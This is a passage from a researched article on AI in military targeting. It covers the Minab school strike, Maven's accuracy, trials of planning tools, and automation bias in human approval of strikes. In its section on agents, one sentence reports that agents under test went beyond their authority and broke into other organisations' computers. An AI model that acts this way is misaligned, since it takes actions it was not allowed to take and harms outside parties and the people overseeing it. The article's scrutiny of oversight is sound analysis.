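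Two other checks might have drawn on separate evidence. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had a team for reducing civilian harm, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. Joint doctrine also gives commanders the option of target vetting, in which officials look at new imagery and at disagreements about what a target is. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is unclear whether the command used this optional process. Staff had to approve more than 1,000 targets within days, which left little time for either check. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

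### Official findings and unnamed officials

Most of this account rests on anonymous sources, and the US government has published no findings. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that an initial internal inquiry had already found that American forces were probably responsible. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was to blame.

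According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since. By October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, after the elections, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), an article on the regional Russian website 72news.ru, still described the causes as undisclosed.

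Independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council published their own findings in September. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they concluded that the missiles hit the intended building, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound next door. That finding doesn't show that the planners knew the building was a school. In their report, quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the experts called the American failure to identify the school reckless and "beyond mere negligence". They also wrote that credible civil society groups considered poor verification and outdated intelligence the most likely explanation. The experts saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the White House rejected the report.

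The details about the analyst, the database and the software come mainly from Bloomberg, whose September investigation drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. The Los Angeles Times article of June quotes documents that Bloomberg had reviewed and answers to Bloomberg's questions, so it seems to come from the same reporters. Indian newspapers later retold the September findings at length. The story's appearance in several papers therefore adds little independent confirmation. The New York Times did its own reporting and also found that an analyst had noticed the school years earlier, though in its version the analyst told one other person. That agreement is stronger evidence than the retellings, although both outlets may have spoken to the same officials.

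The death toll is also uncertain:

- Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead in April, among them 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026).
- Iranian state media gave 168, most of them children, AP reports.
- The UN experts counted at least 178 deaths in two strikes, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd. That leaves at least 156 for Minab, the same as the prosecutor's figure.
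- The Los Angeles Times estimated about 120 children and nearly 200 people in all. Bloomberg's September figures were at least 123 children and more than 150 people.
- Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the total at 175 or more.

A journalist interviewed by Fox News in March objected that every figure came from sources close to the Iranian government. The research group Airwars has since searched public sources for the victims and recorded their names and ages. AP used that work to reconstruct the strike, and Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100. This lower figure is the firmest available because other researchers can check the list of names.

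### What part the software played

American planners were using the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that it replaced "eight or nine systems" with one display (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). This saves a great deal of time, but it can also make contradictions harder to notice. An officer who consults two systems may see that their reports conflict, whereas a single display may show only the combined result.

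Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" (quoted in Hindustan Times). People familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also found no evidence that Maven had malfunctioned.

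Palantir's answer is about what the company had agreed to do. Software can meet its contract and still mislead people, for instance if it makes a record that nobody has checked for seven years look the same as one from last week. It is not known whether Maven did this at Minab.

Accounts of how the school became a target also differ. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times in the same month that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no published evidence shows that the school was one of them. Maven may have proposed the site, raised its priority, or only displayed a target that planners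 had chosen long before.

It is also unclear whether the tool containing the analyst's remark was among Maven's 150 inputs. If it was, Maven had the warning and did not flag it. If it wasn't, Maven couldn't have found the remark, although it might have found the school on a public map. Lawfare argues that the military's use of AI in the kill chain was not the problem. That is fair of the database error, which was years older than the software, but it doesn't explain why trained staff expected Maven to catch such errors.

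After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that would rule it out. Targeting experts have also suggested automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. These checks would probably have helped at Minab, where the school operated openly, but only if they used information from outside the targeting database. A tool that reread the same entry would have repeated the error that the building was a naval facility.

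## What the AI models do and how often they are right

AI models make mistakes even when every database record is up to date, because they estimate what an image shows or which weapon suits a target. Public accuracy figures cover only parts of the work, and most come from armed forces that want to use the software or companies that want to sell it.

### Inside the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to soldiers, starting with drone video. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The name now covers many AI projects, including image-recognition models from several suppliers. Staff use the Maven Smart System software to view and act on those models' output. A figure for "Maven's accuracy" usually measures an image model's performance, so it is weak evidence of how well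 the rest of the system works.

US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. The sources include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson described the display as "Google Earth for war", a map of white dots, each with a position, a description and a label of friend or foe.

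The Pentagon's public demonstrations show how a target moves through the system. An image model finds a possible target in live video and puts a yellow box around it, and a person can confirm or correct the label. The user then selects the target, and the software lists the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user can order the strike on the same screen and watch the result. The demonstrations don't show how closely staff followed these steps in Iran.

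Less is certain about the language-model tools, because CSIS bases its description on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides AI assistants that can access an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code. The underlying model was Anthropic's Claude, whose future in the system has been in doubt since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

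Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, by applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. His memo also gave the Pentagon's digital and AI office 30 days to take over oversight of Maven. The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network together.

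The best-known evidence for Maven's value is a reduction in staff. CSIS quotes an assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it leaves out the people elsewhere who label images and maintain the software. It also covers only efficiency and gives no figure for how many targets the 20 people identified correctly.

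Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Working twelve hours every day, that person would have had about five minutes per target.

Maven combines several jobs that need different tests:

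| Job | What goes in | What comes out | How testers can score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Images, video, radar | A box, a label and a confidence score | Share of real targets found, and share of detections that are right |
| Ranking targets or weapons | Target list, positions, ranges, fuel | An ordered list | Share of options that would work, or agreement with experts |
| Generating courses of action | Orders, intelligence, available forces | Plans with units and timings | Expert checklists or simulated battles |
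| Answering questions | A question and the records to search | A written answer | Facts right, facts missing, and support in the records |

### Finding rare targets

Engineers train a detector on images in which people have marked and named the objects. In a new image, the detector draws a box around each object it recognises and gives it a label and a score between 0 and 1. The software shows users only the detections that score above a threshold, which somebody has to choose.

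Suppose drones film 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the targets will find 90 and miss ten. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900 objects, it raises 495 false alarms, so only 90 of the 585 flagged objects, or about 15 per cent, are real targets. Yet the detector has judged 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its supplier could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate, and a program that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate by the same measure.

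The share of flags that are right depends on how common targets are. If half of the 10,000 objects were targets, the same detector would make 4,500 correct detections and raise 250 false alarms, so 95 per cent of its flags would be right. A test on a training range full of tanks can therefore make a detector look far more reliable than it will be over a town. If targets were as rare as before, the detector could wrongly flag only about one non-target in a thousand, instead of one in twenty, for nine out of ten flags to be right. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss some real targets.

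A detector with 495 false alarms can still save an analyst a lot of work. At 30 seconds per object, an analyst would need 83 hours to look at all 10,000 objects and about five hours to look at the 585 that the software flagged. The danger is that people will treat the flagged objects as confirmed findings without checking them.

The analyst also makes mistakes. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects such as tanks 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven. If an analyst judged each of the 585 flagged objects with 84 per cent accuracy, they would approve 76 real targets and 79 false ones. This assumes that the detector's mistakes are no harder to judge than other objects, which is generous, since a tractor that fools software may also fool a person. Later checks against other sources should remove some of the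 79 false targets.

Those percentages are now out of date, but Livingstone was still citing the 60 per cent figure in March 2026, and no newer public figure seems to have replaced it. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has "improved dramatically" since 2024 but gives no new accuracy figure. Readers could learn little from a single percentage anyway without the numbers of missed targets and false alarms.

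Bloomberg also reported that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. Models do badly in unfamiliar terrain because they learn the background along with the object. If most tanks in the training images stand on sand, snow can hide features that the model relied on. An enemy can also hide such features on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

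The Army hopes to let developers and soldiers adjust models near the front, according to *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025). This should help once a unit has images of the new terrain and equipment, but in the first days of a war the unit may have few of these images, and someone still has to label them correctly.

A detector's confidence scores can mislead in a similar way. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 out of 100 detections with a score of 0.9 are right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident. Calibration can fail when targets become rarer, even if the model hasn't changed. In the test where half the objects were targets, a flag meant a 95 per cent chance of a real target, but over the town the same flag means a 15 per cent chance. An officer who sees "95%" needs to know where engineers measured it. The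 Pentagon doesn't appear to have published calibration results for Maven.

### Ranking targets and weapons

Software that ranks weapons for a target can follow its rules correctly and still put a bad option first. Suppose a howitzer can hit a vehicle in two minutes, a drone in five and a jet in twelve. Software that ranks by time puts the howitzer first. If a family lives nearby, the drone's smaller missile may be the better choice, but the software can account for this only if its data includes the family and its formula gives them some weight.

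The US Air Force tested AI for weapon matching in the summer of 2025, in its second Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Six company teams and one military team watched crews work without AI, spent two weeks building tools for them, and then compared crews with and without the tools. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software responded in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

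The announcement gives no percentage for either group. In the trial, one tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time. The announcement says a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 per cent, but that is a prediction the trial did not test.

Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the team behind the trials, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software took about eight seconds and the crews 16 minutes, but that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In an example he gave, the software matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud, which could prevent the sensor from detecting the target. He expected later versions to include such factors, and thought people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

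He also counted ten options from the software and three from the crew, a much smaller gap than the official 30 to one. The two figures may cover different things. More options are a doubtful benefit. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, a crew would face about 90 invalid options for each problem, and some would probably look sensible.

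Testers can check whether a weapon has the range and the right sensor, but ranking targets by importance is harder to score because experts may disagree about whether a bridge matters more than a radar. Livingstone reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance within Maven and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. A draft written to justify a strike is a poor test of whether the strike is lawful. A more useful draft would also list the evidence against the strike, such as a recent image showing civilians at the site.

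### Generating courses of action

A course of action is a plan for which units do what, where and when. COA-GPT, a research system that Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich published in 2024, uses a language model to write such plans. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes how a commander enters the mission as text or images and receives courses of action within seconds. Goecks and Waytowich tested their system in a military version of the game StarCraft II. Researchers can run the same battle many times in a game, but the enemy, terrain and supplies follow much simpler rules than they would in a war.

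In the third DASH trial, later in 2025, seven teams built planning tools for American, Canadian and British operators. The problems included long-range strikes and moving aircraft to new bases. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article from an Air Force public affairs office, gives the initial results. The tools produced plans in under a minute, and the best reached 97 per cent "viability and tactical validity". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans passed.

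The article does not define "viability", identify who judged the plans or give the number of plans behind either percentage. It lists the factors the tools considered, which were risk, fuel, time limits, routes and the combination of forces. If a plan counted as viable when the aircraft had enough fuel and arrived on time, a computer would have a large advantage, because these are calculations, but the test would show less about whether the plan was wise. The 48 per cent also needs an explanation, since half of trained crews' plans are not normally unusable. The crews may have been working under unusual time pressure or without their normal tools.

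The comparison also favours the software because it sets the best tools against typical human performance. Weather played only a limited part, because the simulation couldn't fully include it and organisers announced events such as closed airfields by hand. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Her estimate is more believable than 97 per cent as a description of their value, and it means that an officer who understands the problem still has to do the remaining fifth of the work.

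Another trial in 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of a combined crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes data on operators' workload and a government-owned program that runs competing companies' tools side by side, but it gives no accuracy scores. The shared program could make the next comparison fairer if the Air Force gave every tool the same problems and published its scoring method.

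In a more open test, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) assessed 20 language models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Most of the team work for Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon. Military planners wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. Each model read the documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. A separate AI model then marked the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that the planners had written.

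The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, results depended on how much reasoning an item needed:

- The models met 58 per cent of the requirements when one document stated the answer.
- They met 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts.
- They met 33 per cent when the answer was a judgement that no document contained.

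About 60 per cent of the failures to include required content were plain omissions, and under 2 per cent were wrong or unsupported statements. The classification relied on keywords and left 28 per cent of the failures unassigned. In one scenario about Cuba, Claude Opus 5 cited a table of seven named partner governments three times, but its brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". A reader would see nothing wrong with that phrase, but a staff officer would need the names to know whose ports and airfields were available.

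The experts also listed mistakes to avoid, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact. Each brief contained three to five of these on average, about two of them critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, at 3.1 per brief, but came fifth for covering what the brief should contain. A headquarters might reasonably prefer it to a model that writes more complete briefs but makes more mistakes. Giving the models more time to reason didn't consistently help.

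One weakness of the marking is that four planners who graded a sample agreed only moderately, and least on the listed mistakes. Another is that the word limit cut some briefs short, and scores rose without it. But the models were just as weak at predicting the commander's next decisions in briefs that never reached the limit, so the limit doesn't explain that failure.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to produce one. A human staff might miss a third of the requirements too. The results are still a good reason not to let a model's brief replace reading the documents, because an officer who sees only the brief can't tell what is missing.

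### Plain-language questions and agents

Language models also let officers ask about the battlefield in ordinary sentences. The software typically searches for relevant records, passes them to the model with the question, and displays its answer. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. An anonymous official at the agency claimed the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Neither this claim nor Batir's measures how often the models' answers are right.

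A model's answer can be no more accurate than the records it draws on. If an officer asks how many enemy vehicles are near the town in the earlier example, the model may correctly report that the system has flagged 585, although only 90 are real targets. This answer is easier to read than a map covered in yellow boxes, but it omits the confidence scores and images that might have raised doubts.

The model may also invent facts, the risk that Anthropic raised about its own models. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind DASH, told Henley that nobody had observed such inventions in the third trial. That is encouraging for tools built for narrow problems, but the organisers could report only the inventions they noticed. Testers can look for inventions by asking questions whose answers aren't in the records and counting how often the model responds that it can't answer. To test for omissions,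 they need experts to list the important facts beforehand, as in MA-Bench. Links to the original records help users catch invented facts, but they don't show users which facts the model left out.

An agent is a language model that can use other software. It selects a tool, processes the result and selects the next step, repeating this until it classifies the task as finished. An agent asked to find a missing missile launcher might search old detections, request a satellite image, compare the two and draft an order for a drone to look more closely. CSIS describes a Palantir blog post from March 2026 in which an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next. The US Army wants command and control to be "adaptive and agentic", a phrase Osborn quotes.

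Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95 per cent of the time, and any one mistake spoils the result, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Agents that check their own work can recover from some mistakes, but they can also build on a wrong assumption for several steps before a person sees the result.

An agent's error can also do harm directly, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. An agent with permission to redirect a drone, for example, can mistakenly move it away from soldiers who need it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had gone beyond their authority and broken into other organisations' computers.

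David Jedynak of Curtiss-Wright, which makes the HUNTR gateway, suggested to Osborn that armies treat an AI system as a user with its own credentials. This is sensible because the network can then limit which records the system opens and log what it does, though the system could still make a bad decision within those limits. Searching and drafting carry much less risk than sending orders, so an army could widely allow AI systems to search and draft, but let only people send orders until it has tested the systems on realistic tasks.

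### Does AI reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of military AI say it protects civilians by making targeting more accurate. It could, for example, spot people near a target whom a tired analyst had missed. But it also makes targets easier to find, which can lead to more strikes. If AI halved the number of civilians killed per strike but commanders carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

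An accurate detection can also lead to the wrong people's deaths, because recognising a vehicle doesn't establish who is inside. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

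Airwars reports that the United States first publicly said Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes after attacks in Iraq in February 2024. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. The available facts don't show whether people working without AI would have avoided the harm.

Somalia offers a larger sample. Maven arrived there in December 2017, according to Manson, and Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

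| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of about 2.4. Minimum deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, but the numbers are so small that a few especially deadly attacks could account for much of that increase.

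The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes without White House sign-off. These changes alone could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike. The "before" period also includes about nine months under the looser rules, so it is not a clean baseline for either change.

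It is also unclear which strikes used Maven. The Intercept, which published the analysis with Airwars, acknowledges other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample. The Somalia figures therefore don't show that Maven increased civilian deaths or support the claim that it protected civilians, although the looser rules could have hidden a real benefit.

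The Pentagon could use its own records to make a much better comparison of strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules and against similar targets. It could publish civilian deaths per strike alongside the total number of strikes. Commanders may have used Maven mainly for the hardest targets, so the comparison would also need to account for how quickly staff had to act and how many people lived nearby.

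## The human approval step: time, information and trust

Armed forces usually answer worries about AI mistakes by saying that a person approves every strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign in Iran, said that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). That could be true whether an officer spends an hour on each target or clicks "approve" every few seconds.

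### Approving, interrupting and setting limits

People can control a weapon in three main ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, which both defend against aircraft and missiles, can each work in two of these ways.

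| Form of control | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Orders every launch | Nothing fires | Patriot's semi-automatic mode |
| Interrupting | Watches, and can stop a launch | The weapon fires | Patriot's automatic mode |
| Setting limits beforehand | Chooses the area, time and type of target | The weapon fires within those limits | A Harpy drone, which searches an area for radars and attacks them |

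An operator can stop a system from firing by mistake only if there is enough time. If the system fires eight seconds after it identifies a threat, and the operator needs ten seconds to notice and understand the alarm, the operator can't intervene in time. If the system must wait for a person to approve each launch, that person doesn't face the same deadline but may start approving out of habit.

Even when one person approves every shot, someone else has set limits in advance on what that person sees. One Aegis setting automatically removes tracks from the screen if they meet preset criteria for false tracks, such as echoes from bad weather, so the officer who approves launches never sees them. Similarly, whoever chooses an image model's threshold decides which objects reach a reviewer.

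### What an approver needs

A reviewer needs enough time and the evidence itself, such as the drone's video, as well as the software's label for an object.

Reviewers also need the skill to recognise mistakes, and they can lose it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a concern that Airbus's automatic protections gave pilots less practice at flying in the rare emergencies when they had to take over. Target analysts who spend years confirming boxes drawn by software may similarly become worse at finding objects without it. Regular exercises with the software switched off would help preserve this skill and show how much of it remains.

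A junior officer needs the authority to refuse a target that a general's staff has proposed. Refusing should also be as easy as approving, because tired people will approve more targets if approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation.

Finally, a refusal has to stop the strike and be recorded with the target. According to Klare, Maven can process damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Unless the software saves the refusal and the reason for it, the same building could appear on the next list and go to a reviewer who doesn't know about the earlier decision. The analyst's unread remark about the school at Minab shows how easily such information can get lost.

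*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Some are, such as whether the screen can show the original video, but an army can still add reviewers, change who may refuse, or slow the pace of strikes during a war.

### How fast the Iran campaign moved

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in that time without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers would have about 29 minutes per target if they all worked round the clock, or 14 minutes if they worked twelve-hour shifts. If two of them had to review every target during those shifts, each reviewer would have about seven minutes per target.

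These figures are only a bound, because they assume that staff did all the reviewing on the day of the strikes. Maven and Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets during the preparations, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). Several people also review each target, and reviewers spend time on targets they reject. The Pentagon has not published the real review time for targets struck on the first day, which could have been less than a minute each or several hours spread over weeks.

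Preparing targets early gives reviewers more time, but their information is older by the time of the attack. A reviewer who approved a building as a target in January still needs to check on the day of the attack that nobody has moved in.

The pace later fell. The Trump administration counted 11,000 targets by the 32nd day, according to Democracy Now!, and Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 after 38 days. These figures imply about 330 targets a day between the two counts, which is consistent with a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, quoted in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). At 330 a day, the same 20 reviewers working 24 hours a day would have nearly an hour and a half for each target.

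However, the later targets may have been harder to judge. As planners use up the targets they prepared before a war, they have to find more during it. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. Planners in that position can slow down or accept weaker evidence. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window for reviewing intelligence, but he gave no figure.

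### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have alleged a much shorter review. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. +972 Magazine, which published Abraham's investigation, adds in *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that officers knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

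Checking that each target is male would find few of Lavender's errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 90 of those 100 are men. The check would remove the ten wrongly marked women but leave all 90 wrongly marked men.

The sources are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their accounts. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the claim that software selects targets. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers may attack. Under the IDF's rules, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander must then decide on the strike after an individual assessment of the likely harm to civilians. An entry in Lavender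 can't be the only basis for an attack.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also doubt the allegation. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they write that the claim about seconds was "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The IDF described what its rules require, while the officer described what he did early in the war. An analyst could complete a required check in 20 seconds, and the officer's habit might have been unusual. Computer logs could show how long reviewers spent on each person and how many they refused, but the IDF's statement includes no such figures.

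If reviews were that short, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that the causes were a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. The pressure could have been severe. According to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, a former Israeli chief of staff said that one AI system could generate about 100 targets a day, roughly 700 times the previous rate of about 50 a year. Training might reduce automation bias, but tired reviewers with too many targets need more colleagues or fewer targets. If commanders knowingly accepted one wrong identification in ten, the fault was in the limits they set beforehand, and a more careful reviewer following the same rules would approve many of the same strikes.

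### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Those were two of only 11 Patriot launches, according to Breaking Defense. In a third incident, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

Army guidance from the previous year had made automatic engagement the default, because crews have very little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile. Their training relied on repetitive drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the accidents, however, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a track that the system had misidentified. Patriot shot down the F-18 after the Army had taken new measures to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years,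 concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

The crews also faced a very different mix of missiles and aircraft from the one they had trained for. In the first 30 days there were nine missile attacks that Patriot might have had to stop, and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If Patriot had mistaken one in 5,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms, and a crew that had learned to treat every alarm as a missile would have been wrong nearly half the time. This is only an illustration, because not every flight passed near a battery.

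On the Navy's Aegis ships, by contrast, several trained sailors help to identify each track, even when the system could do it automatically. A 1991 manual warned them that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction. Yet the crew of USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter despite having correct data.

In the CSET brief, Kahn and colleagues use this contrast to argue that an organisation's rules and training shape how far people trust a machine. The contrast doesn't establish whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer, because the accidents were few and the two services faced different threats. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains both Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot cases differently, arguing that the software's developers had too little contact with the people who would use it. The reused track number on Vincennes would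 fit this explanation.

### Experiments on trust in machines

Accidents are too rare and too varied for researchers to measure automation bias from them alone, so they have also tested it in experiments. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023 preprint, published 2024) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

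In a survey of 9,000 people, those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most experience. This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers more confident in AI before it makes them better at judging it. But the survey provides little evidence about real experts, because only 25 participants correctly answered both questions that tested their knowledge of AI.

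In May 2025, researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were of a similar age and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice on a task that people could have solved by looking carefully, an estimated 8 per cent of cadets changed their answer to follow it, compared with 18 per cent of the comparison group. The difference is encouraging, but it rests on only 20 cases in which cadets made this mistake. Other differences between the groups may also have contributed. The cadets did better in practice rounds, and the comparison group had taken the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

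Kahn and colleagues call their findings the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. However, the participants were cadets who had not yet become officers, and they were not under fire. The researchers suggest repeating the test with mid-career officers.

They also report that cadets and the public ignored correct AI advice equally often, in about 44 or 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include people whose first answer was already correct, so they had nothing to change. The 236 cadets did five easy tasks each and received AI advice on about 44 per cent of them, or about 520 trials. The researchers analysed 516, so they can't have left out many cases in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

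Cadets changed their answers almost equally often for a human and an AI adviser, but nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing" as when told that testing was still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random, so cadets could not judge its accuracy from the label, although Kahn and colleagues see their response as well-judged trust. Officers may be just as impressed by a target-recognition model that passed its tests on a range full of tanks but is being used over a town.

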